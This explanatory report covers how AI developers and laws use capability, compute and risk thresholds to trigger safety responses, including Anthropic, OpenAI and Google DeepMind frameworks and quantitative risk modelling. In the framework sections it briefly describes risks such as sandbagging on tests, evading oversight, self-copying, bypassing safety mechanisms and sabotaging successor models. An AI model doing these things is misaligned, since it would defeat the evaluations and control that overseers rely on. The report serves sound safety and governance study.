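# Using a Few Measured Indicators to Trigger AI Risk Responses

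## What does it mean for one indicator to trigger a response for a whole system?

The developer of a large AI model cannot check everything the model might help someone do, so it runs a limited set of tests. For some tests, it decides in advance how it will respond if the result passes a threshold, for example by tightening security, releasing the model to fewer users, or halting training. An *indicator* is what a test measures. A *trigger* is an indicator combined with a threshold and a response decided in advance. The indicator is usually narrow, such as how well the model answers questions about virology, but the response affects the whole model and everyone who uses it. Most indicators are *proxies*, which people measure in place of what they care about.

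Many triggers of this kind appear in *frontier safety frameworks*, the policies in which developers publish how they test their most capable models and what they do at each threshold. Companies began to publish these frameworks in September 2023. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve in the December 2025 edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). The frameworks change often. Anthropic's started at version 1.0 in September 2023 and is at version 3.4 in METR's *Published company policies*.

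### Why developers watch so few things

The harms in question are rare and severe, so there are few cases to count. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) cites the American rule for aircraft, which allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying. Aviation regulators can set such a number because they have data on how aircraft fail. Frontier AI has no comparable record, according to *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and its failures may be of kinds nobody has seen.

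Developers also cannot measure the danger directly. The most informative experiment on whether a model helps people build weapons would be to have people build them with its help, which is unsafe. Safer approximations are expensive and slow, so developers mostly rely on quick tests.

Protections also take a long time to prepare. Guarding a model against a well-equipped thief takes planning and hiring, and researchers have not solved the problem of getting a model to refuse dangerous requests reliably. Campos and colleagues want developers to do most of this work before the final training run, partly because commercial pressure to cut corners grows as a release date approaches.

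*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers: acting early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data leaves society exposed. A trigger is one way to address this dilemma. In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea the year before, described *if-then commitments*: if an AI model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until they are. People who disagree about when or whether X will arrive can still agree to such a commitment, because it requires the protections only once X arrives. If X never arrives, developers pay for little more than testing.

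In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) calls a capability that triggers a response a *tripwire capability*, and he does not think every risk deserves one. He asks for a plausible path from the capability to the harm, a description precise enough to guide a test, and some prospect that the capability will arrive soon. The protections must also be hard to build, since a developer can adopt easy ones straight away. And the damage must be very large: a real chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. Fraud may fail that last condition, because banks would notice the early incidents and spend more on detection before the losses grew. Harms that build up through many small incidents are a poor fit too. That leaves six candidates: two concern chemical and biological weapons, two cyberattacks,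 one persuasion and one the automation of AI research. Karnofsky offers them as educated guesses, without in-depth analysis.

### One trigger, from the harm to the response

Karnofsky's most detailed example starts from a catastrophe in which somebody with no special training makes and releases a chemical or biological weapon. He says scarce expertise is a large part of what prevents this today. Few people know how to produce such weapons, and very few of those people want to.

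The next link is the capability that would remove the obstacle, which is the ability to advise a novice as well as a human expert could over a long exchange of questions and photographs. Anyone with access to such a model would have an expert adviser. The Carnegie Endowment primer roughly defines the novice as someone with a college education, no deep relevant experience, and perhaps $50,000 and six months. It counts a model as having the tripwire capability if the model's advice gives this person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10 percent.

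A test then has to stand in for the capability. Ideally, experimenters would take two groups of such novices, give one group the model and the other only search engines and textbooks, and compare how many succeed. The difference would be the model's *uplift*, meaning how much better people do at a task with an AI system than without it. Nobody can run this experiment, because every success would produce a weapon. Karnofsky lists substitutes from most to least realistic. Volunteers can attempt harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty. A human expert can play the model over a chat channel, which shows where novices get stuck and what advice helps them continue, and experimenters can then use the transcripts to write questions for an automated test. The cheapest option, and the most common when he wrote, is a set of questions about chemistry and biology.

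Such a question set is deliberately much easier than the task that matters. A model that does badly on it can hardly serve as an expert adviser, so the developer can stop testing there. A high score does not establish that the model can guide an amateur through months of laboratory work, only that the test can no longer rule this out. When models score so high on a test that it cannot distinguish between them, the test has reached *saturation*, and the developer needs a harder one.

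For that situation, Karnofsky proposes *limit evals*, the hardest evaluations that anyone could in principle run within about a year. In one such eval, the model would guide an amateur through an entire safe task that is as difficult as making the weapon. Test designers could then design cheaper tests so that a model that fails them would very probably fail the limit eval too. A model that passed a limit eval might still lack the tripwire capability, but no practical test could show whether it did, and he argues that the developer should then assume a strong possibility of danger and act on it.

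A low score also means little unless testers have tried to raise it. *Elicitation* means using better prompts, extra training or additional tools to bring out a model's best performance. A capable model can look harmless if testers do not try hard enough. Even if they do, *ruling out* a capability means showing with enough confidence that the model has not reached the threshold, which is less than proof. Karnofsky doubts that full certainty will ever be possible.

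The threshold is the test result at which the response is required. Because the tests are easier than the real task, a developer can set the threshold to trigger the response when the capability seems near, before it is clearly present. The *buffer* is the gap between the capability level that triggers the response and the level believed to be dangerous.

The response is the last step. In Karnofsky's example, the developer may offer the model only where a determined person would reliably fail to get the advice from it, and may store it only where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to steal its *weights*, the learned numbers that make up the model. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither release nor keep such a model, which probably means pausing development once the warning signs appear.

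This is also where the narrow indicator begins to affect the whole system. Anyone who has the weights can use all of the model's capabilities and undo its training to refuse harmful requests. Researchers have methods for suppressing only the dangerous knowledge, but Bengio and colleagues report that current methods can be fragile and can unintentionally affect other abilities. So a finding about biology affects how a company stores and sells a model that most people use to write code or letters.

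### How strong must the protections be?

In his example, Karnofsky uses words like "reliably" and "highly unlikely" to describe what the protections should achieve. Campos and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, try to replace such words with quantities in their framework, using three terms from risk management in older industries.

*Risk tolerance* is the maximum acceptable level of risk, ideally stated as a probability and a severity over a set period. If severity is hard to measure, the tolerance can instead be the probability of a described scenario, such as a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. A *key risk indicator* (KRI) is a measurable signal of how high a risk is. It is usually a test result, but it can also be something outside the company, such as growing use of language models in cybercrime. A *key control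 indicator* (KCI) is a measurable signal of how well the protections work, such as the number of times a month that users "jailbreak" the model, meaning they trick it into breaking its own rules.

When a key risk indicator (KRI) passes its threshold, the key control indicator (KCI) paired with it must reach its own threshold. In an example that Campos and colleagues label fictional, a developer must maintain a specified level of security if its model scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking ability. This requirement is meant to keep the risk of economic damage on the scale of $500 million below 1% a year.

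They claim that fixing any two of these three things (the tolerance, the KRI threshold, the KCI threshold) determines the third. A toy calculation with invented numbers makes the claim concrete. Let *k* be the yearly chance that an unprotected model at the KRI threshold leads to a given disaster, *c* the share of that chance which the protections remove, and *T* the tolerance. The developer stays within its tolerance if

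*k* × (1 − *c*) ≤ *T*

If *k* is 5% and *T* is 1%, the protections must remove at least 80% of the risk. If the best protections available remove only half, the developer must keep the model below the score at which *k* reaches 2%. A developer that goes ahead with *k* at 5% and *c* at 50% has accepted a risk of 2.5% a year, even if it never stated that figure.

Campos and colleagues thought the industry was in this last position in early 2025. No developer had stated a risk tolerance in their sense, so each developer's choice of safeguards set one implicitly. They also think few protections exist for the gravest risks, so capability is the main thing a developer can vary. They say a developer that cannot reach the required KCI threshold must pause development.

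The algebra is easy, but finding *k* is hard. It requires a risk model, a step-by-step account of how a given test result leads to harm in the world, with a probability on each step. Campos and colleagues concede that present methods cannot rigorously show that a KCI threshold keeps risk below the tolerance. Until they can, any two of the quantities determine the third only on paper, and a developer who fixes two will still have to guess the other.

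Some developers have not set thresholds for their indicators. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 10% on whether it defined key risk indicator (KRI) thresholds for all its risks. The company had described benchmarks that could serve as indicators, but it had not stated what result would call for action, so the benchmarks could not trigger a response.

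Pairing KRIs with KCIs has a further limit: once a model clearly has dangerous abilities, more tests of ability cannot show that it is safe. The developer then needs positive evidence that the model will not cause harm. A *safety case* is a structured argument, based on such evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Campos and colleagues noted in early 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated a process that could give this kind of high assurance for large language models.

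### Four places to put the threshold

A threshold can be set at different points between a model's development and the harm it might cause. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes four types.

A *compute threshold* is an amount of computation used in training, above which duties apply. Training computation is easy to measure, and so far, more of it has gone together with more capability, but it is the indicator least directly tied to harm. Better algorithms let developers achieve the same capability with less computation, so the threshold can miss a small model with harmful abilities while flagging many large, benign models for evaluation. The Forum considers it at best a first filter.

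A *risk threshold* is at the opposite end. It limits the estimated likelihood and size of the harm itself, much as SaferAI's risk tolerance does. This is the most direct type of threshold but the hardest to use, because reliable estimates do not yet exist. Bengio and colleagues found that frontier safety frameworks typically contain no explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power.

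*Capability thresholds*, which include Karnofsky's tripwires, each describe a level of ability at which stronger protections become due. They are better indicators of danger than computation is and are easier to test than risk, which has made them the usual choice. METR found them in nine of the twelve frameworks. Their weakness is that the same ability can matter more or less depending on how people use the system after release.

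An *outcome threshold* starts from a result the developer considers intolerable. The developer writes down scenarios in which someone misuses a model to produce that result, then tests whether its own model would uniquely enable one of them. The Forum gives Meta's framework as its example. Because the model must uniquely enable a scenario, one that adds nothing to what an attacker can already get elsewhere does not cross the threshold.

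Developers often arrange several thresholds into *risk tiers*. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) defines these as categories based on expected harm that specify in advance which mitigations and responses apply.

### Two inferences, and how they fail

Whichever type they pick, developers infer the harm from the indicator and draw conclusions about the whole system from the part they have measured.

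A model that passes tests in a controlled environment does not necessarily raise risks in the world, a gap that Karnofsky describes as inherent. The gap depends partly on factors outside the model. If governments restricted access to key materials and DNA synthesis tightly enough, even expert advice might not be enough to make a weapon, and a score that indicates great danger today would indicate much less.

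Karnofsky says he left some capabilities off his list because another seemed a good proxy or early warning for them. For instance, AI that automates AI research stands in for AI that does research on its own in many other fields. One argument for this approach is that protections overlap. Strong security for a model's weights helps against many threats, perhaps including some that nobody has thought of. But Bengio and colleagues describe AI capabilities as "jagged", meaning that systems excel at some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones, so a result in one area may be weak evidence about another. Campos and colleagues give an example of how a measurement could mislead. A developer might assume that a model's dangerous knowledge comes from its training, and test for that, but a model that can take in very long documents could learn the same things from material that a user supplies. They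 recommend open-ended *red teaming*, in which experts probe the system without a fixed list of dangers, to catch such surprises.

When either inference fails, the trigger can *miss*, meaning that the model is dangerous but the indicator stays below the threshold, or raise a *false alarm*, meaning that the indicator crosses the threshold but the model is not dangerous. Poor elicitation and dangers that no test covers cause misses. Memorisation causes false alarms, because a model that has seen similar questions in its training data may answer them well without being able to do much else. A miss can do far more harm than a false alarm. Karnofsky compares the harm from a basic biological weapon with COVID-19 and arrives at possible damages in the trillions of dollars, whereas a false alarm delays or restricts useful applications, which he also considers a significant harm. A wider buffer reduces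 misses but causes more false alarms.

When an indicator triggers safeguards and no harm follows, often nobody can tell whether the alarm was false or the safeguards worked. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers applied heightened safeguards as a precaution, either because early warning alerts had gone off or because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold. If no one builds a weapon with such a model, either explanation could be correct.

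## Which indicators do developers and laws use, and what does each set off?

AI developers mostly describe dangerous abilities in words and then judge whether a model has them. Laws in the European Union, California and New York instead use the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model.

### The thresholds in three frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, much of which goes back to 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. On September 1, OpenAI still applied the existing thresholds to its model Astra. Google DeepMind (2025) issued the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025 and amended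 it to version 3.1 on April 17, 2026.

The table shortens the thresholds but stays close to their wording. For Google DeepMind, it uses the wording of September 2025.

| Developer and risk | Indicator | Threshold | Who decides | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: known chemical and biological weapons | Capability tests and other evidence, chosen case by case | The system can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and use, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Keep protections at least as strong as today's: filters on dangerous exchanges, vetted exemptions, searches for jailbreaks, security controls |
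| Anthropic: new chemical and biological weapons | As above | The system can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts whose absence is the main barrier to developing new weapons | As above | Extend the same protections to more uses; identify the worst threat pathways and advise policymakers |
| Anthropic: misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Capability tests, plus how people use the system and what it can access | People rely heavily on a system that could plausibly commit sabotage and so make a later global catastrophe substantially more likely | As above | Publish the system's abilities and tendencies, the monitoring in place and the level of risk |
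| Anthropic: automated research | Pace of AI progress; ability to replace research staff | Models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | As above | Security research projects, logs of all critical development work, alignment assessments, stronger red teaming, reports with outside review |
| OpenAI: biology and chemistry | Automated tests with preset scores, then closer study | *High*: meaningful help for novices in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021. *Critical*: an expert can develop a highly dangerous new threat with the model's help, or the model can complete the whole production cycle without people | OpenAI's leadership, advised by its Safety Advisory Group | *High*: sufficient safeguards before deployment. *Critical*: safeguards during development too |
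| OpenAI: cybersecurity | As above | *High*: removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. *Critical*: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without people, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | As above | As above |
| OpenAI: AI self-improvement | As above, plus pace of progress | *High*: equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. *Critical*: fully automated AI research | As above | As above |
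| Google DeepMind: misuse | Early-warning tests with alert thresholds | Enough uplift in weapons or cyberattacks, or enough power to manipulate people, for additional expected harm "at severe scale" | Google's corporate governance bodies | At the alert: assess the risk and plan a response. At the critical level: a safety case before external launch |
| Google DeepMind: AI research | As above | The model has sped up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates, or can automate any Google AI research team at comparable cost | As above | As for misuse, but also before large-scale internal use |
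| Google DeepMind: loss of control | As above | The model understands its situation and evades basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out its undermining human control | As above | Added monitoring, including of the model's written reasoning |

All three companies decide for themselves whether a model they want to sell has crossed a threshold. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the directors. The board's and the trust's approval is required only if the decision relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway. Under OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of internal safety leaders, judges whether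 safeguards are sufficient, but leadership can decide otherwise.

### What the wording requires

Anthropic has one weapons threshold concerning amateurs and another concerning professionals. The first covers known weapons and people with, for instance, an undergraduate science degree. The second covers new weapons that could do damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse, and considers a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes. Anthropic asks whether such a team could use the model for work that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

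"Otherwise" here means in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI similarly measures biological help against the tools of 2021, and gains in research productivity against a 2024 baseline. Fixed years matter because if developers compared each model only with its predecessor, every step could look small while the total grew large.

Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI depends partly on how the company uses its models. It covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have both wide access to sensitive assets and a moderate ability to act alone and in secret. Anthropic expects this to apply first inside AI companies, where a model might tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. Testing a model alone could not show whether it meets the threshold, because the same model could fall below it in an office that uses it to draft letters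 and above it in a laboratory that lets it train other models.

The threshold for automated research is the most quantitative, and it can be met in two ways. One is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace its whole research staff at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The other is for the pace of progress to double. Because progress compounds, this means making two ordinary years' gains in one year. If developers use three times as much training computation in an ordinary year, and better algorithms make each operation three times as productive, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years bring 9 × 9 = 81, so the pace has doubled when a single year brings an 81-fold gain. Doubling each researcher's output might fall well short of that, because doubling what goes into research does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

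The new pace must also be double both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has seen sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. For example, progress on a hypothetical index might once have run at 10 points a year and would now have slowed to 5, except that AI tools bring it back to 10. AI has doubled the pace, but the threshold is not met because progress is no faster than it used to be. Anthropic, which clarified this in July 2026, wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic self-acceleration, and in this example the old trend might just continue.

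The wording covers a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company relied on an expected doubling in November 2026, when it stated in a share prospectus that it had met the threshold.

OpenAI sets its Critical threshold for the same danger much higher. An AI agent that surpasses human research scientists would meet it. So would a model generation's worth of improvement in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, if sustained for several months. This speed criterion is roughly five times the 2024 pace, while Anthropic's is double. Google DeepMind gives no multiple and asks whether progress has become "substantially" faster. If AI research sped up threefold at all three companies, Anthropic would have crossed its threshold, OpenAI would not yet meet its speed criterion for Critical, and Google DeepMind's result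 would depend on what "substantially" means. OpenAI's High threshold would probably apply earlier, but it requires fewer safeguards.

### How a test result reaches a decision

OpenAI first runs automated tests for which it has set *indicator thresholds*, scores that suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold. A high score leads to slower and more expensive work, such as trials with human participants or probing by specialists. The Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation. The company applies High or Critical safeguards only after people have reached a judgement.

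OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it deploys a High model, but for a Critical model it must have them during development. A Critical model could be dangerous even if no customer ever used it, for example if someone stole it or if it attacked other systems from inside the laboratory. OpenAI classified Astra as Critical for cybersecurity in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains this threshold as the ability, given suitable tools and access, to find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance.

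Safeguards during development can take a lot of computing power. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's protections by stage. Researchers keep models in sandboxes (closed-off computing environments). Once colleagues start to use a model, staff test its alignment and watch its behaviour closely. The company adds protections against misuse when outsiders get access.

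OpenAI applies its High and Critical levels only to its three *tracked categories*. It also has *research categories*, which The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes as risks that OpenAI understands too poorly or cannot yet test well enough. They include models that copy themselves without permission, models that get around safety mechanisms, and *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. OpenAI is developing tests for these risks, but a bad result would not trigger a High or Critical response. Leaving sandbagging without such a trigger is awkward because it would undermine the tests in the tracked categories.

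Google DeepMind defines *critical capability levels* (CCLs) as the points at which a model could cause severe harm without further protections. Below each CCL, it sets an *alert threshold* on its early-warning tests, low enough that a model should trigger the alert before it could reach the CCL unnoticed between two rounds of testing. When a model triggers an alert, the company must examine how close the model is to the CCL and draw up a response. When a model reaches a CCL, the company must make a safety case before launching it externally and, if the model could speed up AI research, also before using it internally on a large scale. Version 3.1 of the company's framework adds *Tracked Capability Levels* in some domains.

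Anthropic separates what it will do from what it thinks the industry should do. For automated research, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even teams backed by leading states could not use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require roughly Security Level 4 on a scale by RAND, a research institute, which means protection against most operations by the most capable cyber powers. Anthropic itself plans to carry out ambitious security research projects and the logging, assessments and reports in the table. It had launched the research projects by April 2026 and expects to achieve the whole plan whatever its competitors do, but it does not promise to reach the security level it recommends. Since version 3.0, it has promised to delay development only in certain competitive situations.

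Anthropic classes a model that crosses this threshold as "highly capable", which has one firmer consequence. If Anthropic then cuts so much from a public Risk Report that outsiders cannot judge the conclusions, it must give at least one external reviewer a nearly complete version. The reviewer publishes an assessment, including an opinion on whether the cuts were reasonable.

### How much of this can anyone measure?

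*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 audit, scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs this process. Assessors read the published frameworks, gave each criterion a percentage for how fully the company met it, and combined the percentages into a total. Totals ranged from 8% to 35%. A framework that combined the best practices found among the twelve would have scored only 52%.

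Anthropic scored 25% for defining its thresholds in quantitative terms. In the winter 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, also found Anthropic's indicators mainly qualitative. A panel of independent experts grades companies for the index from A to F in six areas, including their safety frameworks.

Both judgements concern version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic has since completely rewritten. The current text has more numbers in the threshold for automated research, but the weapons thresholds still depend on words such as "significantly". The audit also scores what companies publish, so a developer with precise thresholds in internal documents would get little credit for them. That is reasonable if outsiders are to hold the developer to account, but it makes a low score weak evidence about how carefully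 its staff test.

Stating a threshold as a number does not make it measurable. "Double the rate of progress" is quantitative, but Anthropic admits in its list of changes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Nobody can observe how fast AI research would have progressed without AI. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that ruling out an earlier version of the threshold had become harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

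METR had the same difficulty when Anthropic gave it extensive access to internal data in the autumn. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure what to make of it. Readers have even less to go on, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

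OpenAI's wording has drawn similar complaints. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, calls the High threshold for cybersecurity vague and objects to its emphasis on automation. A model might greatly help human hackers long before it could replace them, and on a strict reading that help would not count toward the threshold.

### The case for flexible wording

Anthropic used to specify more of its tests and protections in advance. It says it stopped because tests chosen ahead of time may miss new dangers, or may be so easy that a model passes them long before it is dangerous. Its most accurate tests also changed so often that it was impractical for the board to approve each one beforehand. It also argues that a list of required controls for a future model may be out of date by the time that model exists. Anthropic now prefers to state what a developer must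 be able to argue and to leave open which evidence will support the argument.

Some of this comes from experience. In the policy's first year, Anthropic completed one round of tests three days after its deadline. On a strict reading, this was a breach, but Anthropic says the extra time improved elicitation. The first policy also required tests to give warning before a sixfold increase in effective training computation could bring a model to the threshold. Anthropic found that no available method could confidently predict what a model would be able to do after such an increase, so it could not verify that its tests met this requirement.

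The drawback of flexibility is that the company can decide what a result means after seeing it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz describes flexibility as the fundamental design principle of version 3.0. Anthropic acknowledges part of the problem, which is that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It thinks the best remedy is for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

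Its reasons are good reasons to replace tests often, but weaker ones for leaving the threshold unstated when testing. Before each round, a developer could publish the tests it plans to run and the scores at which it would act, then explain any departure from them. It could still change its methods but would have less freedom to reinterpret the results.

### Why the law counts computation

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. All three laws use training computation to determine which companies they apply to.

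| Law | Compute threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ floating-point operations | The provider notifies the European Commission within two weeks, evaluates the model, assesses and reduces systemic risks, reports serious incidents and secures the model |
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | More than 10²⁶ operations | The developer publishes a transparency report before deployment and reports critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days; if its revenue exceeds $500 million a year, it also publishes and follows a safety framework |
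| New York, RAISE Act (takes effect January 1, 2027) | More than 10²⁶ operations | Developers with revenue above $500 million a year publish a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours |

A developer can estimate the figure before training starts. For the usual kind of language model, the number of operations is about

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and *D* is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That makes roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold and below the American ones.

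An outsider can check the estimate from the hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format common in training. Ten thousand of them running at 40% of that speed would take about 29 days to reach 10²⁵ operations and most of a year to reach 10²⁶. A company that rents out computing power can see how many chips a customer uses and for how long without looking at the model.

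Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) largely on these grounds. They add that training costs rise with computation, so a high threshold spares small firms and university groups. But like the Frontier Model Forum, they think regulators should use the threshold only as an initial filter. Crossing it should lead to notification and testing, and the test results should help determine which protections the model needs. The European duties largely follow this pattern.

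In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker argues that current compute thresholds are short-sighted and likely to fail. The relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale. Small recent models often outperform much larger ones from a year or two earlier. If governments use compute thresholds anyway, she wants them to adjust the thresholds as the field changes and combine them with other measures of risk.

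Heim and Koessler also expect regulators to update the thresholds and add other measures, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about whether a rough filter is better than none. Developments since 2024 have made the filter more likely to miss a dangerous model.

### Better algorithms and longer reasoning

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that better algorithms halved the computation needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that pace continued, a model that took 10²⁵ operations at the end of 2023, when EU negotiators agreed on their threshold, would take about 4 × 10²³ three years later, some 23 times less. The estimate is rough. The data are consistent with a halving time of anywhere from five to fourteen months, which would make the reduction anywhere from 6-fold to about 150-fold. Even at the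 low end, the threshold now corresponds to a considerably more capable model than it did when legislators chose it.

Reasoning at run time weakens the link in another way. Since OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, developers have trained models to work through a problem at length before they answer, and these models generally do better on hard problems when they can reason for longer. The EU total includes computation used to improve a model before release, such as by fine-tuning it or producing artificial training data. California's includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. Neither includes the computation the model then uses to answer a user's difficult question. Two users can therefore get quite different levels of ability from the same model, even though its training total hasn't changed.

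Models from the Chinese company DeepSeek show how large these two effects can be in combination. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token, on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula above gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold. DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning, with comparatively little extra compute, to turn V3 into the reasoning model R1. In January 2025, it reported that R1's results on reasoning tasks were comparable to o1's. On this estimate, R1 fell below all three legal thresholds even though it was one of the strongest reasoning models of its time.

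Even within one company, the better model can be the one trained with less computation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI used less training computation for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5, because the company put more effort into the later stages of training, where it could get larger gains for the money.

The European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below 10²⁵ operations, provided its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above that threshold. The criteria include benchmark results and the number of users. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new act of parliament, and a provider whose model exceeds it can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. California and New York have no comparable way to cover a powerful model trained with little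 computation, although a California agency must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

Large developers will probably remain covered for now, since they continue to train very large models. SB 53 requires them to describe the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but lets them choose and word those thresholds themselves. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU Act, is stricter. Signatories agree to define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it, although none of their thresholds for biological weapons gives a figure for how much help from a model is too much.

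## How is the threshold chosen?

A company or regulator can set a threshold for "too much help" by deciding how much harm it will accept and working backwards to a test score. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) set out a six-step procedure for this in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They work at SaferAI, where most of the framework that pairs key risk indicators with key control indicators originated. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the procedure to nine kinds of cyberattack.

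### From a scenario to a test score

The modellers begin with concrete scenarios, because "cyber risk" in general is too vague to estimate. For cyberattacks, they combine types of attacker, target and method into 560 possibilities, then keep nine that are realistic and that AI could plausibly make worse. One is a ransomware attack in which a criminal group of about ten experienced people, with roughly $1 million to spend, breaks into a company of 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in its public web application. The group steals the company's data, encrypts the original copy and demands around $100,000.

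They then split the scenario into parameters:

expected yearly damage = number of groups × attempts per group × chance of success × damage per success

To estimate the chance that the attack succeeds, the modellers divide it into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hacking tactics, such as getting in, gaining administrator rights and moving through the network. The attackers must succeed at every step, so the modellers multiply the chances of the individual steps, and small improvements in each one compound. If each of five steps has an 80% chance of success, the whole attack has a 33% chance. Raising each step to 90% with AI's help would increase that to 59%.

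The modellers next set a baseline, which is the value of each parameter in a world where attackers get no real help from AI. They estimate it from incident reports, case studies and industry statistics, and a specialist reviews the result. Data are scarce because attackers seldom publish their failures and victims often keep quiet. To test whether a review would catch mistakes, Murray and colleagues falsified three of twelve probabilities, along with the reasons for them, before sending them to a reviewer. He objected to all three, which is encouraging, but this was a single test with one reviewer.

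The fourth step is to choose the indicators. A benchmark qualifies if it is not saturated, researchers accept it as a meaningful measure, and its tasks resemble the attack. The modellers also want scoring that stays the same over time and tasks they can rank by difficulty. Of two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks, they kept Cybench, whose hacking puzzles they rank by how long the fastest human team took, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws. Neither tests whether a model can deceive an employee or negotiate a ransom, so the estimates for those parts of an attack are based on hacking tasks that have little to do with them.

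Experts then estimate the uplift. They estimate the value each parameter would have if the criminals had full access to a model and a given task were the hardest it could reliably solve. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. For each estimate, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. The experts work alone at first, discuss their reasons as a group, then revise their estimates in private. This is a version of the *Delphi method*, a structured way of collecting expert judgement.

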